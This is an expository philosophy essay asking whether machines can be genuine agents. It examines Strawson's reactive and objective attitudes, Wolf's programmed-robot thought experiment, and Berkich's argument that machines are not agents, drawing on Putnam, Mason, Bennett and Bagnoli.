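# Can machines be genuine agents? Rationality conditions and the objective attitude

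## What do "agent" and "objective attitude" mean here?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent, in the most general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. Whether machines can be agents is a question for the philosophy of action, which studies what separates the things someone does from the things that merely happen. A machine here is an artefact that works by physical or computational mechanism, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a chatbot. Machines have effects, and engineers call some of them "agents", but philosophers disagree about whether a machine ever acts as an animal or a person does, or whether talk of what it "wants" and "decides" is only a convenient way to describe a mechanism.

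Two lines of argument conclude that machines do not act. One starts from how it makes sense to treat a thing. People resent, thank and reason with one another, but they adjust, repair or switch off a machine, and on this view the difference shows that machines are not agents. The other holds that agency needs a kind of rationality that only persons have. A "person" here is any being with the self-conscious, reason-guided life usually credited to adult humans, which a newborn baby may lack and something non-human might in principle have. Both arguments depend heavily on what "agent" means, and philosophers use the word in several senses.

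### Three grades of agency

In the loosest sense, nearly everything is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the example of fire, which is active with respect to the log it burns. But a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense that the fire does not. The entry also describes a tradition, at least as old as Plato and Aristotle, that distinguishes what animals do from what humans do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice, and treats the human actions as exercises of reason.

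The cat is an example of *minimal agency*, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires. It seems to want the bird and to think it is behind the hedge, so it creeps forward, and it changes course if the bird hops to the left. This model comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that a reason for acting is a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it, and that the pair also causes the action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, but the haircut is still his reason, because that desire and that belief are the ones that caused him to go. Larry need not have deliberated, so the model can seem to fit a cat too, though Davidson thought that only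 creatures with language have beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about what it is to have a belief or a desire, and whether a machine has minimal agency depends a good deal on which view is right.

Some writers use the same phrase for something less demanding. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, credit bacteria with "minimal agency" because a bacterium regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself alive. Their account requires no mental states, but it does require a metabolism, so it excludes existing artificial systems for a reason unrelated to rationality. Below, the phrase always has the richer meaning, which includes something like belief and desire.

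*Rational agency* is the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A woman choosing between a job that pays better and one that would keep her near her ill father uses this capacity when she asks which consideration ought to count for more. She may also conclude that she would rather not be ruled by her wish for the money. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this last step distinguishes persons from other agents, because a person has desires about her own desires and cares which of them move her to act. A cat has desires, but as far as anyone can tell it doesn't evaluate them.

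*Responsible agency* is the kind that makes someone a proper target of blame, gratitude and moral demands. Suppose an adult promises to drive a friend to hospital, then stays at home to watch a football match. The friend can fairly blame him, and would have owed him thanks if he had come. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) imagine a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is an agent because it is conscious, behaves purposefully and responds to its environment, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame for theft. On the standard view that Formosa and colleagues report, an agent can be blamed only if it can deliberate rationally and understands moral concepts well enough to know what morality requires. If that is right, all responsible agents are rational agents. It is less clear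 that all rational agents are responsible agents, since we can at least imagine a creature that weighs reasons with great skill but has no sense that anything is owed to anybody.

Proving that something lacks responsible agency therefore doesn't prove that it lacks minimal agency, as the bear shows. This is easy to forget in debates about machines, because people often have different grades of agency in mind. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less independently. By that measure, they see little reason to deny a "smart" robot vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent", since it learns a map of the room, checks the dust level from time to time and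 switches itself on or off as the level changes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also offers an account of AI agency that does not require mental states analogous to human ones.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi sets a stricter standard for agency. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports a May 2026 symposium at which she argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. At the same meeting, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed asking which capacities matter for the question in hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. He divides agency into minimal, intentional and rational levels, much as this report does, except that his minimal level requires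 no beliefs or desires and his intentional level adds them.

Defining the terms does not settle the dispute. Formosa and colleagues define basic agency broadly enough to include a bacterium, but they still deny it to current AI systems, arguing that designers fix those systems' objectives in advance. Chai and Railton disagree with them about machines even at this basic level. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their central case. This bias makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. A test based on the behaviour of adult humans may well exclude machines, but if it also excludes cats and infants, it has probably picked out something narrower than agency.

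### Resentment and the quality of someone's will

The argument from how people treat things takes its terms from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which is about determinism, roughly the thesis that the earlier state of the universe and the laws of nature together fix every event, including human actions. Philosophers whom Strawson called pessimists held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame or punishment. His optimists replied that these practices are justified anyway because they regulate behaviour effectively. Strawson thought that the optimists had left out something vital, and that the pessimists wrongly looked for it in an obscure kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. He looked for it in the ordinary feelings that people have when they deal with one another.

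If someone treads on your hand, the pain may be just as sharp whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt or a wish to hurt you. But in the second case you will generally feel a resentment that you would not feel in the first. Similarly, you feel grateful to a person who meant to help you, but not to one whose plans benefited you unintentionally. In each case you are responding to what Strawson calls the quality of the other person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that his conduct shows. Strawson calls these responses *reactive attitudes*. They include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and the kind of love that two adults can feel for each other.

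Strawson thinks these attitudes rest on a demand that other people show us some degree of regard. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties, and feel indignation when somebody flouts it. We also acknowledge it as a demand on ourselves when we feel guilt or a sense of obligation. This demand matters for machines because, as McGeer explains in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, it only makes sense to direct reactive attitudes at agents who can understand the demand and live up to it.

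### Excuses and exemptions

Resentment can be out of place for two quite different reasons. Strawson calls these only two groups of considerations, but Russell's account of the lecture in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments* uses the now-common names, *excuses* and *exemptions*.

An excuse, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" or "it was the only way", removes resentment for one act. If the man who promised his friend a lift to hospital didn't arrive because another car ran into his, she has nothing to resent. She could still resent him for other acts, but the excuse shows that he had as much goodwill towards her as she could ask for in this one.

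An exemption puts the person himself outside the range of such attitudes, either for a time or altogether. Strawson's examples include "he's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic", as well as milder, temporary pleas such as "he wasn't himself". If the man had stayed at home because of a delusion that the hospital was a prison, his friend would not search his conduct for signs of ill will. For the time being, she would stop seeing him as someone of whom she can make that kind of demand. Yet Strawson still calls the exempted person "the agent", and small children do want things and pursue them with determination. In the terms used above, an exemption withdraws only responsible agency.

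### The objective attitude

When the reactive attitudes lapse in this way, the *objective attitude* tends to replace them. To take this attitude towards another human being, Strawson says, is to see him as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", or perhaps simply avoided. The attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger or the reciprocal love of adults. He adds that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you may fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

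Someone who takes the objective attitude toward a person can negotiate with him but not reason with him. A police officer who regards a hostage-taker as deranged can still make him offers and threats, choosing each for its likely effect. To reason with the man, the officer would have to give him reasons to judge for himself, and be open to hearing that they were bad ones.

The word "wholly" in that remark matters because Strawson says the two attitudes are profoundly opposed but not altogether exclusive. He describes people who have to combine them. Parents move gradually from training a small child to holding the child to account. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, aiming to make the suspension unnecessary. Strawson also allows that people can view normal adults objectively for a while.

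Strawson says that the objective attitude is appropriate toward someone we see as incapacitated for ordinary relationships, perhaps because he lives in a world of fantasy, because unconscious purposes drive his behaviour, or because he has no moral sense. Russell finds this too thin. In his view, Strawson conflates abnormality and immaturity with incapacity, and offers only scattered remarks about which capacities count. This complaint has force against the lecture as an answer to the pessimists, and at least as much force against any attempt to apply the lecture to machines. A machine is neither an abnormal human nor an immature one, so anyone who thinks the objective attitude is appropriate toward machines has to say which capacity they lack.

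Strawson did not need to settle that, because his question was about determinism and he never mentions machines. He answered that determinism gives us no reason to take the objective attitude to everyone. It does not imply that people never know what they are doing or that they are all deranged, and when we do view someone objectively, our reason is never that their behaviour is determined. He also thought that accepting a theory could not lead human beings to give up the reactive attitudes. If we could choose whether to keep them, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose. Others turned his distinction into an argument about machines, using a robot imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf.

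### Valid, sound and question-begging

An argument is *valid* if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument *begs the question* if nobody would have grounds to accept one of its premises without already accepting its conclusion. Such an argument may be sound, but it can give a doubter no reason to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it requires an act of murder, when the dispute is over whether an execution counts as murder. "Machines are not agents, because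 only living things can act" also begs the question, unless the speaker has a separate reason for thinking that only living things can act.

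## How does Susan Wolf's robot lead to an argument that machines are not agents?

In *The Importance of Free Will*, Wolf (1981) imagines a robot that looks and behaves exactly like a human being. A programmer determines everything it does and chooses, and any thoughts it may have, so nothing about it surprises him. After building it, he continues to program its responses on "a day-to-day or moment-to-moment basis". Wolf compares him to an author writing a character or, better, to a magician who completely controls a human being's thoughts and movements.

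Suppose this robot has worked in the next office for ten years and has just lied to your employer about you. Then you find out about the programmer. Wolf thinks that if you were purely rational, you would stop resenting the robot for the lie, stop feeling grateful to it for past favours, and regard it "solely with the objective attitude". You could still have some feelings about it, but not the reactive ones.

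Don Berkich, a philosopher at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes Wolf's reasons in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*. Wolf says the robot may choose its actions, but only because its programming makes it choose them. Thoughts that look or sound like reasons may come before its decisions, but it does not reason its way to those decisions as we do. It also lacks ultimate control over its values, personality and actions, and is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

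Wolf later gave up the idea that responsibility requires ultimate control. In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), which Fischer and Ravizza (1992) review in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, she argues that nobody could have such control. Her reason is that either something made the agent what she is or nothing did, and a self that accounts entirely for itself seems impossible. She says responsibility instead requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. If so, we can't exempt the robot merely because something outside it made it what it is, since that is true of everyone.

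The book also describes a professor, Rose, who watches a film on television instead of marking exams. God foresaw this choice when he created her world, and its physical laws fix every movement of her body. Wolf still holds Rose responsible, because nothing in her psychological history and the laws of psychology ruled out marking the exams. Fischer and Ravizza are unconvinced, because Wolf also believes that wrongdoers deserve blame only if they could have done the right thing. They don't see how she could then blame a murderer who was physically unable to do anything but pull the trigger. But if Wolf is right about Rose, a maker's perfect foresight doesn't cancel responsibility either. Her verdict on the robot must then rest on her other reasons, which are that it doesn't really reason, or that its reasoning makes no difference because the programmer settles what it will do.

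### The robot's place in Wolf's argument

Wolf was writing about human freedom. As Berkich describes her project, she wanted to know whether it would still be rational to resent and thank people if we discovered that their actions were determined. Strawson would have weighed the gains and losses to human life, but Wolf says the objective attitude is the only way of "living in accordance with the facts" about the robot.

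Wolf thought the loss would be terrible for human beings in general. Sommers (2007), in *The Objective Attitude*, quotes her description of a world where everyone takes only the objective attitude to everyone else. People there still imprison thieves and say "thank you", but only to encourage or discourage behaviour, and they choose their friends much as we choose clothes or furniture. Sommers replies that people who saw one another as natural things could still love and cherish one another, as many of us love our dogs without supposing that their affection is a freely given gift. Shabo (2012), in *Incompatibilism and Personal Relationships*, defends the gloomier view, arguing that friendship and mutual love require us to care in a particular way about the other person's attitudes towards us, and that the objective attitude removes this kind of caring.

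The example of the ten-year colleague suggests why the robot seemed so clear a case to Wolf. Once you know about the programmer, the robot's kindness is no longer evidence that the robot itself thinks well of you. But Wolf chose an extreme case, with a programmer permanently attached, and did not present it as typical of machines. The argument about machines in general is Berkich's reconstruction.

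### The three-line argument

Berkich sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If something is an agent, it is not rational to take the objective attitude towards it.
2. It is rational to take the objective attitude towards machines.
3. So machines are not agents.

The argument is valid. Suppose a delivery robot were an agent. By the first premise, it would not be rational to take the objective attitude towards it. But the robot is a machine, so by the second premise it is rational to take that attitude. These cannot both be true, so if the premises hold, the robot is not an agent. The same reasoning works for any other machine.

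The argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. "Machines" has to mean every machine, because a premise about most machines would allow exceptions. "Rational" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. If the first premise means that the objective attitude misrepresents agents, and the second means only that the attitude is useful, the conclusion doesn't follow. It is often useful to treat a delivery robot as something to manage and repair, but it can also be useful to treat a difficult uncle that way, and he is an agent. Berkich adds that the argument shows at most that machines are not agents, and would need stronger premises to show that they never could be.

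The conclusion also goes further than Wolf does. She says that the robot is not "a free and responsible being" in the sense that our reactive attitudes assume, which denies it responsible agency, but in the same passage she allows that it might choose its actions. A thing that chooses might well have minimal agency, as a cat does, even if nobody should blame it for anything. The argument stays close to Wolf's view if "agent" in the three lines means "responsible agent", but if the word also covers cats, the first premise needs a defence beyond her robot example.

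### A robot that someone operates

Berkich rejects Wolf's view that only the objective attitude is appropriate towards her robot. A programmer normally writes instructions in advance, and the machine then carries them out. Wolf's programmer has to respond to each new situation, so he needs to know what the robot is seeing and hearing and to send instructions back at once. Berkich argues that this makes him an operator, and the robot a human-shaped version of the remotely operated vehicles used to explore the ocean floor or the inside of a nuclear reactor. On this view, the robot's agency is the operator's agency. If the robot plays a cruel trick on you, the operator has played it, and when you yell at the robot you are yelling at him. Berkich concludes that reactive attitudes towards the robot are appropriate.

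Berkich is right that you can resent somebody through a machine, but we learn nothing about the machine from this. A woman who receives an abusive call may shout into the phone, but she resents the caller and can still regard the phone as a thing to repair or replace. Wolf could accept everything Berkich says about the operator and keep her verdict on the robot. Her description of the robot as a vehicle for somebody else's plans is close to his own.

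Berkich gives a harder case, in which the operator is a brain in a vat. The brain sees through the robot's cameras, hears through its microphones and can act only by moving its motors. If this operator used the robot to murder someone, Berkich says, it would make no sense to lock up the brain and leave the robot free. Here the robot is more like a body than a phone, and we ordinarily express our resentment of people to the bodies in front of us. But then the murderer is a person with a mechanical body. If a man punches you with his artificial arm, you resent him, and the arm is still not an agent.

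The operated robot doesn't help to prove that machines are not agents either. Fischer and Ravizza describe a woman, Martha, who rescues a drowning child from the sea because Maxine has activated a device in Martha's brain that controls her decisions and actions. They judge that Martha is presumably not responsible for the rescue. Yet she is human, and on another day she might have chosen to save the child herself. In a companion case, Max has put a similar device into Joe's brain to make sure that Joe carries out his plan to push a child off a pier. Joe never wavers, so the device only monitors him, and Fischer and Ravizza hold him fully to blame. Martha is excused because someone else's control actually produced her action.

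Wolf's comparison with the magician supports the same conclusion, because his victim is human too. If the objective attitude suits the operated robot, that is because somebody else is operating it. The same reason would apply equally to a human in that position, but not to a machine that nobody was operating.

Wolf's phrase "day-to-day or moment-to-moment" also covers a robot that falls between remote control and ordinary programming. The programmer might send it instructions each morning and leave it to get through the day. If that morning's instructions included the lie to your employer, you should resent the programmer. But if the programmer told the robot only to "protect your position in the office", and the robot came up with the lie itself, Berkich's point about the operator no longer settles whom you should resent.

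### A robot that runs by itself

Suppose instead that the programmer writes the instructions once, installs them and has nothing more to do with the robot. Wolf's stipulation that it behaves just like a person implies that it would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. Berkich objects that this assumption begs the question. If the robot did behave like a person, he says, there would be "no reason whatsoever" to take the objective attitude towards it, because whatever makes us think we are responsible agents would be equally true of the robot. He accepts that Wolf's verdict would be plausible if people could tell the robot's behaviour from a human being's.

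"No reason whatsoever" is too strong. Behaviour is only evidence of the quality of will that reactive attitudes respond to: a man who treads on your hand out of spite may move exactly like a man who was pushed. Mason, in *Reactivity and Refuge*, says that some of Strawson's exemptions work by breaking the usual link between what a person does and the attitudes it expresses. A fact about a robot's workings could break the link in the same way, even if it had no visible effect. In the later paper *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) reports the sceptics' view that sophisticated behaviour alone is never enough to establish a human-level mind. He thinks they help the field by insisting on such points, but finds some of their demands excessive.

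Hilary Putnam's *Robots* (1964) contains an example of the kind of fact that might matter. Putnam considers the complaint that a robot only "plays" its behaviour as a record plays music, so that when it makes us laugh we are enjoying the programmer's wit. He grants that this would be fair if the robot's brain were merely a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. Suppose your colleague in the next office is a robot with such a library. You give it a present, and it thanks you warmly because the programmer foresaw the present and stored a reply. Even if the programmer left years ago, the thanks are as much his work as if he were at the controls. The robot behaves that afternoon just as a grateful person would, but you would still have good reason to doubt that it was grateful.

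Putnam also explains that this robot could not pass for a person indefinitely, because it could never learn anything its programmer did not already know. He contrasts it with a robot that begins as helpless as a newborn baby and picks up our culture by growing up among human beings. If this second robot eventually invents a joke, its programmer did not invent the joke, only a system that could produce new ones. The programmer would not generally know how the robot was going to behave, just as a psychologist who knew every law of human psychology would still be little better than anyone else at predicting what people do. Wolf's description does not fit this second robot, because the robot can surprise its programmer. The description fits the library very well, but people would sooner or later notice that the library was not a person.

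Some philosophers instead think the decisive fact about the robot is that it isn't alive. Putnam reports an argument of this kind from Paul Ziff. If something in your garden looks and grows like a flower, but you take it apart and find gears and tiny furnaces, you will call it a clever mechanism rather than an unusual plant. Ziff infers that a thing's structure, not its behaviour, determines whether it is alive, and that only living things can be conscious. In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), Douglas Long likewise argues that only living creatures literally have psychological states, and that defenders of machine consciousness too readily treat a thing's biological nature as irrelevant. If Long is right, a robot's behaviour cannot express ill will, because the robot has no will.

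Putnam replies that we judge plants by their structure because plants don't do much. With something that behaves like an animal or a person, the way its behaviour is organised should count for far more. He imagines two androids with the same psychology and the same degree of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. He thinks it would be dogmatic to call the first conscious and the second a mere machine. Putnam was writing about consciousness, and he concluded that we have to decide whether such robots are conscious rather than discover it. But if both androids take in a complaint, weigh it and change what they do because of it, anyone who takes the objective attitude only to the hardware android has to explain why the material makes a difference. Wolf's robot example doesn't provide that explanation, because the reasons she gave concern the robot's programming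 and not what it is made of.

Calling a robot "programmed" can describe how it works or how it came to work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes a dispute about whether this history matters. On *internalist* theories, responsibility depends only on the agent's present psychology, while on *externalist* theories it also depends on how the agent acquired that psychology. An internalist would have to treat two robots with the same inner workings alike, even if one had learned its values over many years and an engineer had installed the other's in an afternoon. An externalist could treat them differently, but would still need to explain which histories matter, since human beings do not choose their starting points either. Putnam makes a similar point about consciousness when he argues that if we discovered that we were artefacts and that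 our makers had anticipated everything we say, the usual arguments against conscious robots would imply that we were not conscious either.

Differences inside the robot can therefore justify the objective attitude if they bear on what the attitude is about. Mason holds that a wholly objective attitude is fitting only when its target cannot respond to the expectations and demands that shape moral relationships. Suppose you complain to your colleague about the lie, and it apologises and corrects the story. If an engineer then showed you that it had replayed a stored apology that any raised voice would have triggered, you would have reason to stop treating it as someone who had listened to you. Learning only that it runs on silicon would not yet give you such a reason.

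## If something is an agent, is the objective attitude towards it always irrational?

The first premise of Berkich's argument from Wolf's robot is that if something is an agent, it is not rational to take the objective attitude towards it. Whether this is true depends on what "rational" means, and the word could mean at least four things here.

Suppose Ruth manages a hospital where one of the surgeons shouts at the nurses. She used to be angry with him. Now she treats his temper as a problem to manage, and arranges the rota so that he works with the calmest staff. A friend who calls her new attitude rational might mean that it is useful, because there are fewer outbursts in the operating theatre and Ruth sleeps better. The friend might instead mean that the evidence supports it, because Ruth has seen a scan suggesting that a brain disease prevents the surgeon from controlling himself. Or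 the friend might mean that the attitude *fits* the surgeon, because he really is as it presents him.

This claim about fit has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the objective attitude is fitting, but it would be just as fitting for Ruth to be angry. In the stronger form, only the objective attitude is fitting, because the disease has destroyed the surgeon's self-control and anger would be a mistake about him. Fit also differs from evidence. If the scan belongs to another patient, Ruth's evidence still supports her attitude, but anger would be fitting because the surgeon could have controlled himself.

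### Useful attitudes and fitting attitudes

McHugh's *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness* describes fittingness as the property an attitude has when it gets things right. Fear fits an escaped tiger, because the tiger is dangerous, but it doesn't fit a kitten. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to be afraid of the kitten, you would have a good reason to try, but the kitten would be no more dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* makes the same point about desire, since a reward for wanting something doesn't make the thing more desirable. Nye's *The Wrong Kind of Reasons* discusses a demon's threat, which can give you a reason to have an attitude without making the attitude fit. Philosophers call these reasons of the wrong kind. They still disagree about how to define them, but bribes and threats are clear cases.

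Moral reasons can also be of the wrong kind. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist or sexist joke, which may be funny even if there are moral reasons not to find it funny.

Usefulness is the wrong kind of reason in the argument about machines because it depends so much on the person who takes the attitude. The argument infers what machines are from which attitudes towards them are rational, and this works only if a rational attitude is accurate about its object. We can't learn whether the surgeon can control himself from the fact that Ruth sleeps better.

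If "rational" meant useful, the first premise would be false. Strawson says that we can take the objective attitude even towards normal, mature people, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister every Christmas for twenty years may get through the next one by observing her sister with detachment. A traffic engineer thinks of drivers as a flow that speeds up when the road widens. The sister and the drivers are agents, and nobody has to think them incapacitated to view them this way. Strawson adds that we can't keep this attitude up for long with normal people, but the premise would rule out taking it even briefly.

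Mason calls this the strategic use of the objective attitude, and she illustrates it with an example adapted from a novel by Alberto Moravia. Camille comes to believe that her husband, Paul, has tried to trade her sexual favours to advance his career. At first her contempt includes a demand, because it matters to her that he recognise what he has done. Mason then imagines a more callous Paul, who answers every criticism with petty cruelty. Camille can't leave him immediately and can't bear to go on minding, so she tries to stop expecting anything better. If she succeeds, he can still disappoint or sadden her, but she no longer quarrels with him. Paul is as capable as ever of understanding what a husband owes his wife. Camille changes her attitude because she needs protection, and according to Mason that reason has nothing to do with whether the attitude fits him.

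The premise also fails if "rational" means supported by the evidence. Suppose you complain to a shop through its website. A notice says that an automated system is answering, and the replies arrive instantly in stock phrases. You stop being annoyed and try different keywords to get a refund. But the system has broken down, and a bored clerk is pasting in the replies. Your evidence supported the objective attitude, but you took it towards a responsible adult who could have helped you and didn't bother. Berkich says that machines are not agents because "to date" it is rational to take the objective attitude towards them. "To date" may refer to the evidence so far. If so, the argument needs a weaker premise, such as that agents usually give us evidence of their agency, and a weaker conclusion.

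### The toddler and the deranged man

For the two remaining claims, which are about fit, the answer depends on what kind of agent the premise is about. A two-year-old who wants a biscuit drags a chair to the kitchen counter, climbs up and opens the tin. When her father takes it away, she hits him. She is clearly a minimal agent, since she has a goal and has worked out how to reach it. But her father would be mistaken to resent the blow as he would resent one from his brother. Strawson says we look at the tiresome behaviour of very young children "with an objective eye" and think about how to train them.

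Another example is a man with a delusion that his neighbours are poisoning his water. He seals his taps and buys bottled water from a shop across town, where he thinks they won't follow him. His belief is insane, but his actions make sense given that belief. If he accuses his neighbours of attempted murder, they may be frightened or sorry for him, but they would be mistaken to take the accusation as an adult's considered insult. Strawson holds that when someone is outside the reach of ordinary relationships, "no other civilized attitude is available" than to see him as something to understand and control.

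The toddler shows that the objective attitude can fit an agent, but the deranged man is the stronger counterexample because he shows that it can sometimes be the only attitude that fits. As Strawson says, parents have to combine the objective and participant attitudes, because young children are already becoming responsible. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2025) similarly argues that human emotions are fine-grained enough to register small differences in how responsible someone is, as our responses to children show when they gradually become partly responsible agents. If so, a mild reproach might fit a five-year-old, although full resentment would not.

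A defender of the premise could deny that the toddler and the deranged man are agents. Some philosophers would say the toddler isn't one because she has barely begun to speak. That reason doesn't apply to the deranged man, who also plans his shopping more carefully than most people do.

A better reply would be that these are not really cases of the objective attitude, which Berkich illustrates with a mechanic's attitude to a car. The father doesn't see his daughter that way, and the neighbours shouldn't see the deranged man that way. As Mason points out, someone who can't respond to moral demands may still have preferences that we ought to consider, and we can wrong him by ignoring them. A mechanic doesn't have to ask what the car would prefer. If the objective attitude is the mechanic's attitude, then perhaps it never fits anything that has wants, and the first premise may be true even of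 minimal agents. But the second premise then becomes much harder to defend, because saying that the mechanic's attitude is right for every machine assumes that no machine wants anything. Anyone who thinks that some machines are minimal agents will deny that assumption.

For rational agents, the answer depends on whether anyone can reason well without a moral sense. A fraudster might plan for years, weigh every risk and abandon a scheme when the figures turn against it, yet have no sense that his victims have any claim on him. Strawson counts the lack of a moral sense as a reason for the objective attitude, so on his view the attitude would fit this man, even though he is a rational agent. Yet Strawson also denies that we can reason with anyone we view wholly objectively. Mason takes him to be assuming that a person who can't recognise moral claims can't recognise the force of any claims,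 even those that others press on his own behalf. That may be true of some people, but the fraudster seems to understand that he owes it to himself to check the figures.

### Responsible agents

The premise is most plausible when it is about responsible agents, but philosophers disagree about whether the objective attitude can fit even them. Bennett (2008) thinks it can. His *Accountability (II)* revises a paper that Strawson praised for setting out the essence of his own position. Bennett takes the core of the objective attitude to be an inquiry into how something is structured or how it works. He agrees that reactive feelings are sometimes "flatly inappropriate", as fear is when there is no danger. For example, it would be inappropriate to reproach a man for a murder that a brain tumour made him commit. But Bennett thinks no rule makes reactive feelings compulsory, so if a colleague lied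 about you, you could either resent him or ask how he came to be such a liar without making a mistake.

Bennett also explains why it can seem as if one of them must be. Anger tends to fade when we think hard about what caused someone's behaviour, and we then take its disappearance for a discovery that he was not to blame. Bennett thinks we have only "dispelled" the anger and have found nothing to disqualify it. The inquiry and the anger could both be fitting, even though it is hard to keep both in mind at once.

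Mason, by contrast, thinks that taking the wholly objective attitude to someone means no longer regarding him as subject to the demands people make of one another. Paul is subject to those demands, so Camille's attitude doesn't fit him, however much she needs it.

Bennett and Mason are largely describing different attitudes. *Relational Objectivity* argues that the usual sharp contrast between the two stances hides several senses of objectivity, and these look like two of them. A doctor who notices over dinner that her friend's eyes have turned yellow is briefly looking at him as an organism. She isn't mistaken, because he is one. She would be mistaken if she also decided that there was no point in holding him to his promises. The argument about machines needs Mason's version of the attitude, because Bennett's fits anything that works in some way and so cannot distinguish machines from people.

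The table shows whether the first premise is true for each meaning of "rational" and each grade of agency.

| If the premise means that the objective attitude is never... | Minimal agents | Rational agents | Responsible agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful towards an agent | False: parents train toddlers | False: engineers plan for drivers | False: Camille needs a refuge from Paul |
| supported by the evidence about an agent | False: evidence can mislead | False: evidence can mislead | False: the clerk seemed to be a program |
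| a fitting attitude towards an agent | False: the toddler | False if someone can reason well without a moral sense | True of Mason's version of the attitude, false of Bennett's |
| the only fitting attitude towards an agent | False: the deranged man | False if someone can reason well without a moral sense | True, almost by definition |

The last entry is true almost by definition. If a responsible agent treats you badly or well enough, some reactive attitude will fit him, so the objective attitude can't be the only one that fits.

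This is the safest way to defend the premise, but it limits the conclusion to the claim that machines are not responsible agents. A machine might still pursue goals as the toddler does, or weigh reasons as the fraudster does. The second premise must also now claim that no attitude except the objective one fits any machine. This is a much stronger claim than that it makes sense to manage and repair machines, and the argument depends almost entirely on it.

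### Who decides where the objective attitude begins?

So far the cases have assumed that there is a fact about whether someone can respond to moral demands, and that our attitudes either match this fact or don't. Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, thinks this leaves out too much. In her view, taking the objective attitude is something we *do* to people, and we have to justify it because it changes their standing with us without their consent. She distinguishes two kinds of justification. *Recipient-oriented* reasons concern the person we take the attitude towards. For example, it would be unfair to blame him for something he couldn't control. *Agent-oriented* reasons concern the interests of the person who takes the attitude. A victim may stop engaging with an abuser to protect herself, or someone may keep a self-obsessed acquaintance at a distance before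 any harm is done. Some agent-oriented reasons are uglier, as when people shut one another out in revenge, or politicians treat opponents as obstacles to deny them a hearing.

Bagnoli gives the example of displaced people arriving at Mediterranean ports. A policymaker who sees them only as a security risk puts them outside the community whose members can make claims on one another. If they resent this, nobody inside has to treat their resentment as a complaint that deserves an answer. She concludes that the line between the two attitudes reflects both who is capable of moral relationships and a struggle between insiders and outsiders over who belongs. Outsiders can contest the line by demanding recognition.

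If Bagnoli is right, which attitude is rational towards a thing will depend on who has the power to decide, so it may seem that no argument can start from that attitude. But her example suggests a reply. The policymaker's attitude is wrong at least partly because he treats the people in the boats as if they couldn't make claims and answer them, when they can. They have something to say whatever he decides, though his decision affects whether anyone listens. The agent-oriented reasons that Bagnoli describes are the wrong kind of reason to make an attitude fitting, even if they motivate people strongly or justify what they do.

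Her point about children is harder to answer. Adults show children that they are hurt or angry before the children fully understand right and wrong, and Bagnoli argues that this is partly how children come to understand them. A girl whom no one reproached at four might be less able to respond to reproach at fourteen. Strawson seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that with children "rehearsals" gradually turn into true performances. The earliest reproaches may be only useful, but they help to create the capacity that later makes reproach fitting. So even if the objective attitude is the only one that fits something today, another might have fitted if people had treated that thing differently. Raising a robot among human beings, as Putnam imagined, would test whether this is ever true of a machine.

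### Could the objective attitude fit everyone?

The argument also assumes that reactive attitudes fit some people. Strawson thought it a mistake to ask for a general proof of this. We can criticise particular attitudes, for instance by pointing out that the man who trod on your hand was pushed. But the whole framework of these attitudes comes with human society, and Strawson wrote that it "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compared it to *induction*, our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. We didn't choose this habit and couldn't give it up, but we can refine it without first proving that it is reliable. He dismissed as a "pitiful intellectualist trinket" the "intuition of fittingness" that some philosophers use to connect free will with blame.

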